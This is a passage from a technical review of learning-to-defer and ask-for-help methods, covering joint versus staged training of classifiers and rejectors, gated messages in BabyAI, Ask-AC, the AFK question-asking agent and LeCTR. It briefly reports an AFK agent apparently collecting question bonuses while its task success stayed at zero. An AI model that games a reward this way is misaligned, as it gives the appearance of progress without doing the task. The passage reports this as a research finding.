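Their first result concerns the size of the classifier, measured by *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. For any class of classifiers with VC dimension d(H), there is some combination of data and expert for which staged training has an error rate higher than joint training by at least

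1 / (d(H) + 1)

For straight lines the gap is at least 25 percentage points, while for a class with a VC dimension of 999 the guaranteed gap is only 0.1 points. They also prove that this worst-case gap is at most d(R)/d(H) for well-chosen classes, so a classifier much richer than the rejector needs little knowledge of the expert.

Their second result, a proposition, concerns data. Joint training needs the expert's answer for every training case, whereas the first stage of staged training needs only true labels. Let n_l be the number of cases with the expert's answer and n_u the number without. The main terms in the bounds on extra error are

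- staged: ℜ_{n_u}(H) + 2ℜ_{n_l}(R)
- joint: ℜ_{n_l}(H) + 2ℜ_{n_l}(R)

If the expert has labelled 4,500 images and another 40,500 have only true labels, the classifier's term is about three times as large for joint training as for staged training. The rejector's term is the same for both, since both methods can learn about the expert only from the expert's answers.

The proposition assumes that H contains the best possible classifier. In that case a classifier gains nothing by specialising, so the main argument for joint training doesn't apply. The proposition also compares only upper bounds on error, and the method with the smaller bound could still have the larger error.

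To test the effect of classifier size, Charusaie and colleagues trained eight classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of expert, keeping the rejector's size fixed. The smallest classifier had one filter in each of its two image-processing layers, and the largest had 100. They repeated the training ten times. Joint training's advantage over staged training shrank as the classifier grew, as the theorem suggests.

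With a three-layer network and an expert who knew five classes, Mozannar and colleagues measured 78.5% accuracy for joint training with L_CE and 62.1% for staged training, a lead of 16.4 points. The lead was about one point in the 2020 paper, which used a 28-layer network. The experiments differ in other ways, so network size may not explain the whole difference.

Charusaie and colleagues then varied the share of images that the expert had labelled, using their largest network throughout. Staged training did better than joint training when most images lacked expert labels. Joint training improved if the network first learned to predict the true labels of the images the expert had not labelled, but it still did worse than staged training when expert labels were scarce.

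Mozannar and Sontag tested another way to deal with the shortage. They had simulated expert answers, based on real human annotations, for 5,000 images, and only true labels for another 50,000. They trained a model to predict when the expert would be wrong, used it to fill in the missing information, and then trained jointly. The resulting system reached 96.3% accuracy and deferred on 48% of images, while staged training reached 95.1% and deferred on 21%. At these rates, staged training would have come out ahead if each request for help were considered more than about 4% as bad as an error.

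Choosing cases carefully may also reduce the number of expert answers needed. Charusaie and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps a set of functions that might predict the expert's mistakes, and requests the expert's answer only where those functions disagree. The number of answers needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly with log(1/ε), whereas with randomly chosen cases it grows at least as fast as 1/ε². But the guarantee assumes that some classifier and rejector together make no errors, and that some function predicts the expert's mistakes perfectly.

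The choice between joint and staged training mattered less on data with real human answers. Mozannar and colleagues used nine such tests, covering photographs, chest X-rays, hate speech and predictions of reoffending. Joint training with L_CE beat staged training in two, tied in one and did worse in six. Their newer joint loss beat staged training in six and did worse in three, but the difference was never more than 1.2 points. Most of these tests used large networks already trained on other data, so one would expect a small gap from the theorem. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying staged training first.

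Joint training is therefore most useful when the classifier is too small to learn the whole task and the expert has answered most of the training cases. Staged training is better when expert answers are scarce and the missing ones are not filled in. It is also practical when a good classifier already exists, because retraining a large model can take days or months. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) makes this point and studies the related problem of abstaining at a fixed penalty. With its loss functions, joint and staged training approach the same solution as the data grow, but staged training did better in the experiments, probably because each stage is easier to optimise.

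### Deferred cases stop teaching the classifier

In the joint loss, the classifier's term is zero whenever the rejector defers, whatever the classifier predicts. The classifier therefore learns nothing from deferred cases and may remain poor at cases it could have learned, which is a form of *underfitting*. This can sustain itself. If the rejector defers a type of case early in training, when the classifier is still weak, the classifier doesn't improve on that type, so deferring still gives the lower loss. The system may be accurate overall even though the classifier performs poorly without help.

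The newer loss from Mozannar and colleagues has this property. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

−log( p_y + 1{m = y} · p_⊥ )

When the expert is right, the network can lower this loss either by predicting the correct label or by deferring. Suppose it gives deferring a probability of 0.9, the correct label 0.05 and the other labels a combined 0.05. The gradient on the correct label's score then has a magnitude of only about 0.003. If the network could not defer, the correct label would have a probability of 0.5 and the gradient's magnitude would be 0.5, almost 200 times as large.

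Their remedy is to add an ordinary classification loss, with a weight w between 0 and 1:

L_w = −w · log( p_y + 1{m = y} · p_⊥ ) − (1 − w) · log( p_y / (1 − p_⊥) )

The fraction in the second term is the probability of the correct label when deferring is excluded. This term applies to every case, including deferred ones. With w = 0.5, the gradient in the example rises to about 0.25, so the classifier learns from the deferred case again.

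Unlike the original loss, the weighted loss doesn't guarantee that minimising it will find a pair that makes no errors when one is available. The classifier also uses capacity on cases the expert could handle. L_CE has the same drawback because its first term always rewards the correct label, which is why the classifier in the two-group experiment didn't specialise. An engineer who expects the expert to be unavailable at times would want a lower w than one who cares only about the system's accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues chose w by testing different values on held-out data.

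Joint training can also fail in the opposite direction. When Mozannar and Sontag tested an adaptation of a loss by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring never appeared to help.

### How asking costs and extra experts can weaken the classifier

Penalizing each request for help can also cause underfitting. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) credits this finding to Narasimhan and co-authors (2022), who showed that the penalty adds unwanted *label smoothing*, meaning that training also rewards wrong labels a little.

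The effect follows from the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which weights each option by how far its cost is below the highest cost. Suppose there are 100 labels, the expert is wrong and the deferral cost is 0.1. Deferring then has a cost of 1.1, a wrong label 1 and the correct label 0. The correct label therefore gets a weight of 1.1, and the 99 wrong labels get 0.1 each, or 9.9 in total. Training pushes the network to give the correct label a probability of only 10%, whereas without the deferral cost it would push towards 100%. The correct label still has the highest target, but by a much smaller margin, so the network needs more data to find it.

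Narasimhan and co-authors proposed a *post-hoc estimator*, which works out the deferral decision after the classifier is trained, much as staged training does. Liu and co-authors (2024) kept joint training and used the network's intermediate results to remove the unwanted smoothing from the loss.

Liu and colleagues found that a similar problem appears without any deferral cost when there are several experts. They trained an image classifier with a growing pool of simulated dog experts, each strongest on five breeds. Every new expert made the pool more capable, yet the accuracy of both the classifier and the whole system fell. The standard loss adds a reward for every expert who is right, which shrinks the target probability of label y from η_y to

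η_y / (1 + A)

where η_y is the label's true probability and A is the sum of the experts' accuracies. If η_y is 0.9 and each expert is right 80% of the time, the target is 0.5 with one expert and about 0.12 with eight. Their remedy rewards only one correct expert per case, the one the network already scores highest.

Two months later, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that this remedy lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right, so an expert with a slightly higher score at the start can crowd out equally good ones. They instead use one set of outputs to estimate the probability of each label and another to estimate each expert's chance of being right. An update to an expert's score then doesn't directly change the label scores. In their comparison, their method was the only one that stayed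 stable as they added experts and beat a standalone classifier on all three real datasets.

This design trains everything at the same time, but the classifier's target is the true probability of each label, with no adjustment for the experts. It therefore loses most of the specialisation that motivated joint training. If the outputs share lower layers, their gradients could still conflict there.

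### Joint training after a warm-up

When a classifier and a rejector are trained together from the start, the rejector can't learn which of the classifier's decisions are wrong until the classifier makes some reasonable ones. Li and Passonneau (2024) addressed this problem in *Joint Training for Selective Prediction*, where the task was grading students' written answers to science and statistics questions. They first trained the classifier alone for ten epochs, then froze it and trained the rejector for ten epochs to defer when the classifier was wrong. They trained the two together only after these separate stages.

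The last phase added a reward for good combinations of classification and deferral decisions. Keeping a correct classification earned 0.5, deferring a wrong one 0.4, deferring a correct one 0.1, and keeping a wrong one nothing. The method took a lot of tuning, with hundreds of other reward values tried and the loss weights adjusted for each dataset.

Li and Passonneau compared joint training with separate training on four datasets, using two kinds of classifier. The joint system was more accurate in all eight comparisons, by between 0.5 and 3.2 points. However, it deferred more often in six of them, and the scoring counted every deferred answer as correct. In the comparison with the largest gain, the joint system deferred 8.6% of answers and the separately trained one 3.4%. Deferring that many extra answers at random would have raised accuracy by about 1.2 points. Joint training also gained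 2.4 and 3.1 points in two comparisons where the deferral rates were almost equal, which is more convincing evidence. Without the reward term, joint training beat separate training in only five of the eight comparisons, although Li and Passonneau write that it always did.

The classifier's unaided accuracy also improved in six of the eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.9 points, and fell by 0.3 to 0.4 points in the other two. For one of those two, the paper also gives a lower baseline, against which accuracy rose. These are small differences between single figures, but there is no sign in them that learning to defer impaired the classifier.

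### The expert's answer is rarely a lesson

In these systems, the training data contain the true label whether or not the rejector defers. The losses use the expert's answer only to determine whether it was right, so when Mozannar and Sontag filled in missing answers, they had to predict only whether the expert would err, not which label the expert would choose. Deferring therefore lacks the later benefit that made asking a question worthwhile in the earlier worked example.

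These classifiers also work on separate cases, so a classifier that learns well alongside its rejector has not dealt with the further interference that arises in sequential tasks.

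## Small simulated worlds: both skills trained together

Grid worlds and simple games are convenient for testing joint training on agents, because a program can answer every request for help and researchers can repeat each run several times.

### The BabyAI gate

Kolb and colleagues started from an earlier design in which the guide sent a message at every step. The guide was first trained as a complete agent, with one part that interpreted the scene and another that chose a move. The first part could pass only one of the nine two-word messages to the second, so training pushed it to encode whatever mattered for the next move in those two words. The part that chose moves was then removed, and the messages went to a new learner. Kolb and colleagues added the gate so that the learner could act without a message.

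The gate is a small two-layer network that takes the learner's internal representation of the scene as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The message gets through if the number is above 0.5. A request is a single bit, so the learner can't specify what information it needs.

The loss is L = L_ce + λg, where L_ce is −log p and p is the probability that the policy gives to the correct action. Opening the gate lowers the loss only if the message lowers −log p by more than λ. On the easiest level λ was 0.3, so the message had to multiply p by more than e^0.3, or about 1.35. Once the learner gives the correct action a probability above about 0.74 by itself, no message can do this, because p cannot exceed 1. On the harder level λ was 0.05, which puts the limit at about 0.95. The learner's reason to ask therefore disappears as it improves, even though λ stays the same.

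Kolb and colleagues approximated the gate's gradient with the *straight-through estimator*, which applies the threshold when the network computes its output but ignores it when the gradient flows back. The gate then gets a learning signal even while it is shut. Because the guide computes a message at every step, the gradient can estimate how letting a little of that message through would have changed the loss. An agent that learns from rewards has to ask to find that out. The estimate is rough because it describes a small change, while the real gate is always fully open or fully shut.

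Kolb and colleagues tested two of BabyAI's 19 levels, with seven runs on each. In GoToObj, the simplest level, the learner has to reach the only object in the room. PutNextLocal requires more skills and has instructions such as "Put the grey key next to the red box". Kolb and colleagues describe the results as a proof of concept.

On GoToObj, the gate stayed open for about ten epochs, and the success rate dipped as the gate began to close. From epoch 30, the learner succeeded almost every time.

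The learner also asked at sensible moments. Kolb and colleagues checked this by forcing the gate into the opposite position and recalculating the loss. Messages helped more at steps where the learner had opened the gate than where it had shut it. During training, the learner soon stopped asking before moving forward, the most common action, but kept asking about turns for longer. Within an episode, it asked often at the start, less on the way, and most at the end, near the object, where a wrong turn wastes two moves. Joint training produced a reasonable asking policy while the task policy was still improving.

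Many of these patterns also appeared on PutNextLocal, but there the learner overfitted significantly, becoming better at its training missions and worse at new ones. Any imitation learner with a fixed set of examples can overfit, so the gate may not be the cause. Still, only one easy level provides solid evidence that this kind of joint training ends well.

### Explaining the dip

The timing of the dip fits Kolb and colleagues' explanation that it came from the loss of familiar messages. When the gate began to close, the learner was less accurate on steps without a message than on steps with one. Its accuracy without messages caught up at about epoch 25, shortly before the dip ended.

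The experiment's design also rules out lost practice as an explanation. The training examples came from recorded runs by the expert, so the learner's requests never changed which situations it trained on. The cause could still be dependence on the messages or the difficulty of learning when to ask, and the experiment can't distinguish between these without a matched-rate control. Training also continued to adjust the guide, so its messages may have changed.

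A similar dip appeared in an agent that did not have to learn when to ask. In *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?*, Bennetot, Charisi and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020) had a Q-learning agent solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, which has 27 states in their three-disc version. Whenever the agent's best Q-value was below a set threshold, an expert made the move. The agent asked constantly for about ten episodes, then began to play alone and needed more moves to finish. This makes the explanation of Kolb and colleagues more plausible, since only the withdrawal of help can have caused the decline here. But part of such a decline comes from the expert making fewer of the moves. The BabyAI dip has the same ambiguity, because the success rate is that of the learner together with its messages.

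Bennetot and colleagues also found that help can slow learning when the agent has no control over it. When the expert took every second turn, the agent needed 3,000 episodes to reach the best solution, compared with 1,000 when it learned alone. They attribute the slowdown to the expert's perfect moves, which kept the agent away from states it needed to explore.

A later experiment on GoToObj does include agents with matched amounts of help. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) used an agent that learns from rewards and can ask a language model to suggest an action. Before each potential request, a gate predicts which answers the model might give and how much reward each would add. The gate then subtracts a margin for error, and the agent asks only if the result is at least as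 large as the penalty for asking. They tried two versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and ran each agent 20 times for 60 episodes.

Asking at every step was worse than never asking, with an average return of about 0.06 against 0.09, because the model's poor suggestions kept overriding a policy that was improving. The gate reached about 0.12 with roughly 80 requests per run, compared with 3,400 for the agent that always asked. Shihab and colleagues then gave other agents the same number of requests, either at random steps or concentrated early:

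| Helper | Gate | Same number at random | Same number early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.100 |

Of these differences, only the gap between the gate and random timing with the smaller model remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On a second level, GoToLocal, the gate did no better than random timing or never asking. It still made about 60 requests per run there, so it had not detected that asking was useless.

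If deciding when to ask had greatly slowed learning, the agents with a fixed schedule should have outperformed those with the gate, but they did not measurably do so. This is only weak reassurance about joint training. The gate calculates its decision from estimates instead of training a policy to ask, so it has less to learn than the gate in Kolb and colleagues' learner. Good timing may also have offset some slowdown. The runs ended early in learning, with returns around 0.1 on a level that the imitation learners eventually solved almost every time. When Shihab and colleagues extended the runs to 500 episodes, the gate's advantage over never asking shrank to 0.016, with a margin of error of 0.022.

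The early schedule is a stronger baseline than it looks. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) attributes its success to good early examples that contain rewards, which give the Q-values steadier targets at the start, when they would otherwise shift most. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) also treats it as a strong baseline, but notes that it can't save advice for critical states. That limitation may be why it failed in one of Torrey and Taylor's Pac-Man pairings. The gate in Kolb and colleagues' learner learned much the same schedule, with constant help for ten epochs and then less and less. Nobody has tested whether the learner would have done as well with a fixed version of that schedule, which a programmer could write in one line.

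### Ask-AC: every answer discourages the next question

In *Ask-AC*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) claim that an agent learns faster when it also learns to ask for help. Their method works with *actor-critic* algorithms, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates the return V(s) from each state. They add an "action requester", a classifier that decides at each step whether to ask or act. If the agent asks, it takes the action an advisor recommends, as in Clouse's set-up.

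The requester learns partly from rewards, with asking treated as one more action. Since the advisor is skilled and requests carry no charge, the agent could come to rely on the advisor and never learn the task. To prevent this, Liu, Chen and colleagues add an advisor loss, averaged over the states in which the agent asked:

L_adv = average of [ CE(a*, π(s)) + CE(act, g(s)) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, a* the advisor's action, π the task policy and g the requester. After each request, the first term trains the policy to choose the advisor's action, and the second trains the requester to let the agent act alone the next time it is in that state.

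The second term affects the requester in the same way whether or not the agent has learned the answer. A network also generalises, so discouraging requests in one state can discourage them in similar states where the agent still needs help. Liu, Chen and colleagues observed that the requester gradually missed states where the agent was unreliable, which lowered final performance. The requester also failed to start asking again after the environment changed. This is a severe form of the moving-target problem, because the loss can push the asking rate down even when the agent needs more help.

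Their remedy is a "state selector" that looks for states where the critic has been wrong. For each state in a batch of experience, it takes the squared difference between V(s) and the return G that the agent actually received. Let L_n be the average of these errors in batch n. The selector keeps a running average

W_n = β·W_{n−1} + (1 − β)·L_n

and calculates

R_n = (1 − β)·L_n / W_n

which rises when the error suddenly grows. It then picks the R_n·δ·N states with the largest errors, where N is the size of the batch, and an additional loss trains the requester to ask in them. Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.9 and δ to 0.1. In a batch of 2,048 states with a steady error, R_n is 0.1 and the selector picks 21 states. If the error jumps tenfold, R_n rises to about 0.53 and it picks 108.

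The researchers tested this in CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. At step 100,000 they doubled the length of the pole without telling the agent. Without the selector, the agent failed to ask in the states where it now needed advice, and was slow to return to its earlier performance. With the selector, it asked more after the change and recovered faster. In a longer test they doubled the length again at step 200,000, and Ask-AC adapted better than both an agent with a threshold rule and one that received advice at every step. Ask-AC also did better in a maze that changed size during training.

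The selector has a weakness that these tests would not reveal. A critic can be wrong because the agent has not yet learned enough or because the outcome depends on luck. In a world with highly random rewards, the selector would keep pushing the agent to ask in states where no advisor could help.

#### Does it learn faster?

Liu, Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on eight tasks that stayed the same throughout: landing a spacecraft, three versions of CartPole, crossing two rooms, and three mazes with a key and a locked door. They counted the steps each agent needed to match the best training score of PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, without help. Here are some of the results, as a share of the steps that PPO itself took:

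| Task | Ask-AC | Advice at every step | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing | 24% | 6% | 33% |
| CartPole, shortest pole | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| CartPole, longest pole | 57% | 49% | 69% |
| Two rooms | 11% | 11% | 23% |
| Maze, 6 × 6 | 11% | 33% | 78% |
| Maze, 8 × 8 | 10% | 37% | 54% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 27% | 31% | 48% |

The averages are simple means of the eight scores. The paper's text gives lower averages. Its figure for Ask-AC, 20.1%, also includes runs with a second base algorithm, and its figures for the other two methods don't follow from the individual scores.

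Ask-AC had an advisor, so it is no surprise that it beat PPO alone. Its win over the agent with constant advice in the two larger mazes is more interesting. That agent had more help and didn't have to learn when to ask, yet it needed at least three times as many steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues think that it copied the advisor too closely and explored too little, much as the Towers of Hanoi agent did when an expert took every second turn. On the spacecraft task, the agent with constant advice was four times as fast as Ask-AC. Ask-AC's speed in the mazes therefore doesn't rule out that learning when to ask slows an agent down. In some tasks, the benefit of less frequent advice may be larger than any slowdown.

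The measure of speed also favours agents with help. The training scores include steps on which the advisor chose the action, so an agent can reach the target before it can do so alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the requester for the final tests, and the agents still did well. In the 8 × 8 maze, Ask-AC scored 0.97 without help, against 0.80 for PPO, so it had no lasting dependence on the advisor. But the final tests don't measure how quickly the agents developed that unaided skill.

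The agent with the threshold rule also had an advisor, which makes it a fairer comparison. Ask-AC needed fewer steps than this agent in all eight tasks, and fewer requests in total. But in the two tasks where Ask-AC had its largest lead, it asked about three times as often per step. The reported numbers of steps and requests imply that, before reaching the target in the 6 × 6 maze, Ask-AC asked on about 21% of steps and the threshold rule on about 6%. In the 8 × 8 maze the rates were about 22% and 8%. A threshold rule with a more generous limit might have closed much of the gap. On CartPole with the shortest pole, however, the threshold rule asked more often, and Ask-AC was still slightly faster.

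Ask-AC also worked with unreliable help. When the advisor sometimes suggested a random action instead of its own choice, the agent did no worse than one without help, provided more than 40% of the answers were genuine. Liu, Chen and colleagues also paid ten people to advise agents in the 6 × 6 maze. Agents with human advisors learned faster and more steadily than those advised by a trained program, perhaps because the people were slightly better at the maze. Some people lost concentration as the session went on and gave wrong answers, and their agents got slightly worse late in training.

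### Learning what to ask as well

The agents described so far only signal that they want help. In *Asking for Knowledge*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) studied agents that also have to compose the question. In their version of BabyAI, a question consists of a function word such as "where's", an adjective and a noun. The vocabulary allows 2 × 22 × 24 = 1,056 combinations, compared with seven physical actions. A scripted source of facts answers any question it has an entry for, relevant or not, and otherwise replies "I don't know".

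In Object in Box, one of the four basic tasks, the agent has to find a particular person's toy. There are two suitcases, and the episode ends when the agent opens either one. To choose correctly, it has to find out which toy the person owns and where that toy is. In another task, Danger, it has to find out which colour of floor tile is deadly. The answers change in every episode, so the agent still needs to ask however much it has practised. In the other two tasks, finding a favourite toy and finding the right key, the agent can search instead of asking, but this takes longer.

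In Object in Box, an answer is useless until the agent knows how to use it, and afterwards it is essential in every episode. An agent that tries asking early will therefore find that it doesn't help. In Kolb and colleagues' grid world, by contrast, messages became less useful as the learner improved.

Plain reinforcement learning failed for this reason or a similar one. Liu, Yuan and colleagues gave a standard agent extra outputs for composing questions and trained everything together on the task reward. The agent succeeded in 49.8% of Object in Box episodes, about the same as an agent that could not ask (50.5%) and as guessing between the two suitcases. By the end of training, it had stopped asking questions.

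The agent that could ask questions also did worse than the one that couldn't on Open Door, the task with the keys. It succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 99.7%, and took an average of 37 steps instead of 26. Liu, Yuan and colleagues suggest that having many more actions to choose from made it less likely to stumble on a useful sequence. This is more direct evidence of a slowdown than the BabyAI dip, because the agent had not lost any help it used to rely on. The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives the standard deviation across the five runs as 22 points in one table and 1 point in another. In a text-based kitchen game in which the agent had to collect two ingredients, the ability to ask lowered success from 24.0% to 13.7%, again with large differences between runs.

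Liu, Yuan and colleagues then made three additions, and called the result the AFK agent:

- a "notebook" that groups related answers, from which the agent reads only the group connected with its instruction
- a "pointer" that limits the adjectives and nouns in a question to words already in that group
- a bonus of 0.1 whenever an answer adds something new to it

The bonus rewards a useful question immediately, even before the agent can use the answer to succeed. With all three additions, the agent solved every basic task in 100% of episodes, and it needed fewer steps than the others on the two tasks where searching also works. Removing any one addition brought success on Object in Box back to about 50%. Across five tasks, average success fell from 99.8% to 87.9% without the pointer, 76.4% without the notebook and 74.1% without the bonus.

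Combinations of two basic tasks were much harder for the ordinary agents, which scored below 1% on five of the six. The AFK agent scored above 90% on five, but never succeeded when it had to both avoid deadly tiles and find the right key. Its best score on combinations of three tasks was 4.8%, and it failed completely on all four together. These results came after 20 to 50 million training steps, depending on the task. Liu, Yuan and colleagues also tested trained agents on two pairings absent from training, where they succeeded 22% and 36% of the time. The agents had evidently learned something general about asking, since the ordinary questioning agent scored almost nothing on those pairings even after training on them directly.

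Rewarding an agent for asking questions may encourage it to ask too many. The kitchen game has far more objects to ask about. On its hardest version, where the agent had to find two ingredients and cut each in the right way, the AFK agent's training reward rose while its success rate stayed at zero. Liu, Yuan and colleagues suspect that it was collecting bonuses for questions it didn't need to ask.

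The agent in *Ask Before You Act* (Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues, 2022) also earns rewards for its questions. It asks a yes-or-no question at every step, such as whether the red door is closed, so it has to learn what to ask but not when. It gains 0.2 for a question that identifies one object in the world and loses 0.2 for a garbled one. The researchers first trained the question generator on every valid phrase, then trained it jointly with the task policy, updating both after each episode with the sum of their losses.

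Murphy and colleagues trained one agent that could ask questions and one that could not. In a world of two rooms, the questioning agent averaged 0.80 and the other 0.74. After both continued training in a harder world of four rooms, the questioning agent scored 0.71 there and the other 0.20. When the researchers replaced the answers in the harder world with random ones, the questioning agent still scored 0.57. About 70% of its advantage therefore remained when the answers contained no information, which weakens the evidence that asking helps an agent adapt, although results varied widely between the seven runs.

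Something other than the answers must account for most of the gain. Composing questions may have worked as an auxiliary task. The question loss also adjusts the layers that process what the agent sees, and a question about a door or a goal earns its reward only if that object exists, so these layers may have learned to represent objects better. If so, training the two policies together helped the task policy through their shared weights, rather than hindering it through conflicting gradients.

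The questions were less impressive. Most were about the green goal square, which appears in every one of these worlds, so asking about it never risked missing the reward. Sometimes the agent asked whether the goal was to the south, received a yes and turned south. At other times its next move had no visible connection to the answer.

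## Training the asking policy on the learner's progress

The AFK agent earned a bonus whenever an answer added something new to its notebook, whether or not the agent then got better at its task. In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018) tried to reward requests based on how much the agent learned afterward. Their algorithm, LeCTR (Learning to Coordinate and Teach Reinforcement), is a form of alternating training.

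### How LeCTR works

Two agents learn a task together and share its reward. Neither is an expert, but each may know something the other doesn't, so each can help the other. Besides its task policy, each agent has an asking policy and an answering policy. The answering policy determines whether to respond to a request and which action to suggest.

Omidshafiei and colleagues distinguish two learning problems. The *task-level* problem is to earn as much reward as possible. The *advising-level* problem is to get the agents to solve the task-level problem sooner.

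At each step, an agent's task policy picks an action. The asking policy then receives the agent's observation and its Q-values for all actions, and outputs "ask" or "don't ask". If the agent asks, the other agent's answering policy receives the same information plus the other agent's own Q-values, and either suggests an action or declines. If it suggests one, the asker takes that action instead of its own choice and updates its Q-values from the result.

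The Q-values give the asking policy some information about how much the agent has learned, so the policy can ask in a certain state early in training and stop asking there later, without any change to its own weights. But Q-values are only a rough summary of what the agent knows. They don't include how often it has tried each action or how much training is left to use an answer.

Training proceeds in rounds, each with two phases:

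1. Reset both task policies and train them from scratch for a fixed number of iterations. The asking and answering policies stay fixed, and the algorithm records a measure of the asker's progress after each piece of advice.
2. Update the asking and answering policies so that advice followed by more progress becomes more likely.

The next round starts with new task policies and the improved advising policies. Because the task policies are reset each round, the asking policy is trained many times on the whole course of task learning, from ignorance to competence. The asking policy doesn't change while a task policy is learning, and the two don't share weights, so neither conflicting gradients nor a changing asking policy can slow task learning within a round. The drawback is that learning to ask takes many rounds.

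### Why task reward is the wrong reward

If an asking policy is trained on the agent's task reward, which is the obvious choice, it is also rewarded for the helper's good moves. A helper that always picks the right move earns full reward whether the learner's unaided accuracy rises from 50% to 90% or stays at 50%.

As in the earlier worked example, a reward given immediately after a request doesn't include what the learner later gains from the answer. If asking has no penalty, the learner may also keep asking even when it learns nothing.

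Omidshafiei and colleagues demonstrated this in a small repeated game. Two agents each choose between two actions, five times in a row, and share a payoff that depends on both choices. The researchers trained the advising policies on task reward, and the agents' return with advice rose during training. They then used the trained advising policies to train task policies, which did poorly when tested without advice. The advising policies had learned to always suggest the best action, so the learners never got the exploratory moves they needed.

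Other methods had the same weakness in this game. In four of them, an expert teammate decided when to give advice and always recommended its own best action. Their learners reached an average value of 0.45, compared with 2.75 for agents that learned without teaching and 4.52 for LeCTR.

#### Measuring progress

LeCTR needs a reward that reflects learning, and Omidshafiei and colleagues tried six. The most direct is the rise in the team's actual performance after the learner updates its policy. Two others are the fall in the learner's prediction error and the fall in its training loss. Another is the size of the gradient, because large updates may go with learning. Another is the helper's estimate of how much better the best action is than the one the learner intended.

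The reward they chose for the final version is simpler:

reward = 1 if max Q(o, a) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here the maximum is over the learner's actions a, o is its observation and τ is a set threshold. Omidshafiei and colleagues call this "value estimation gain", although it measures how high the Q-value is, rather than how much it has risen. It can still favour fast learning because the learner starts from scratch each round, so the sooner its Q-values pass τ, the more of the later advice earns a reward. But advice continues to earn a reward after that point, so the agents have little reason to stop. A penalty for asking can correct this. When the researchers subtracted 0.5 for each piece of advice, one agent took over the advising and the other mostly stopped giving any.

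The designer also has to choose τ, the threshold for what counts as progress, although LeCTR doesn't need a threshold for when to ask.

### What the results show

The two larger tests were grid worlds. In Hallway, the agents move left or right along a corridor of 17 squares and earn a reward of 1 if they reach opposite goals. Each sees only its own position. Room has the same rules on a grid of 17 by 5 squares. Here are the final values and the areas under the learning curve, both measured without advice:

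| Method | Hallway, final value | Hallway, area | Room, final value | Room, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 0.56 | 36 | 0.42 | 22 |
| Clouse's threshold rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torrey and Taylor's importance rule | 0.67 | 39 | 0.57 | 48 |
| LeCTR, rise in team performance | 0.25 | 21 | 0.11 | 6 |
| LeCTR, helper's estimate | 0.21 | 12 | 0.20 | 11 |
| LeCTR, fall in prediction error | 0.19 | 15 | 0.26 | 25 |
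| LeCTR, fall in loss | 0.13 | 13 | 0.37 | 30 |
| LeCTR, size of gradient | 0.22 | 27 | 0.56 | 56 |
| LeCTR, chosen reward | 0.77 | 71 | 0.68 | 79 |

With its chosen reward, LeCTR roughly doubled the area in Hallway and more than tripled it in Room. With each of the other five rewards, the Hallway agents reached less than half the final value they reached with no teaching. An asking policy trained on a poor reward can therefore leave a learner worse off than no help, though it doesn't always. In Room, two of the five rewards were worse than no teaching on both measures, but the gradient reward was better on both, and in the repeated game all five beat no teaching.

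Rewarding the most direct measure of progress, the rise in team performance, did worse than no teaching in both grid worlds and was the worst of the six rewards in Room. Omidshafiei and colleagues explain that this reward varies a lot with the learner's starting weights, which sometimes made training unstable. It also takes extra games to compute after each piece of advice. They suspect that their chosen reward works best because a yes-or-no signal filters out noise. The table compares all six rewards on the same games, so the chosen reward's result benefits somewhat from selection, though its lead is large.

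A harder problem is that the same reward trains both the asking and the answering policy, so some of the damage from bad rewards may have come from bad answers rather than badly timed questions. Bad answers may also have contributed to the zeros for Clouse's rule, because the helper in that comparison was an expert teammate that suggested what it would have done itself. In Hallway, the two agents earn nothing unless they reach opposite goals, but a teammate heading for one goal will probably send the learner there too. An agent that asks often would then get a lot of unsuitable advice. Omidshafiei and colleagues observed that methods that advised too much did badly in both grid worlds.

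The zeros are therefore weak evidence against threshold rules in general. Isolating the asking policy's effect would require combining LeCTR's learned answers with a threshold rule for asking, and its learned asking policy with fixed answers.

### What the training costs

The areas in the table exclude the rounds spent training the advising policies. Each round took 50 iterations of task learning in the repeated game, 100 in Hallway and 150 in Room, and LeCTR's benefit stabilised after roughly four to six training epochs. Even if an epoch is only one round, the Hallway agents needed 400 to 600 iterations to learn a good asking policy, and they discarded nearly everything they had learned about the task in the process.

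A researcher could instead use that training on several pairs of agents that learn without help, and keep the best pair. The untaught Hallway agents averaged 0.56, with a spread of 0.35 between runs, which is about what one would see if three runs in four reached LeCTR's score of 0.77 and the rest scored zero. If so, the best of four pairs would reach 0.77 more than 99% of the time, with no more training than four rounds of LeCTR. Agents in LeCTR's last round would still learn faster, since the successful untaught runs would have an average area of about 48, compared with LeCTR's 71. But LeCTR looks like a poor choice for someone who needs to solve Hallway only once.

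Training an asking policy makes more sense if the policy can also help with other tasks. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested this with mirrored versions of Room. They took agents that had learned one version and trained advising policies to help them learn its mirror image. They then froze the advising policies and used them on a new pair of versions. With this advice, the area under the learning curve was 68, compared with 24 for agents that learned the last version without advice.

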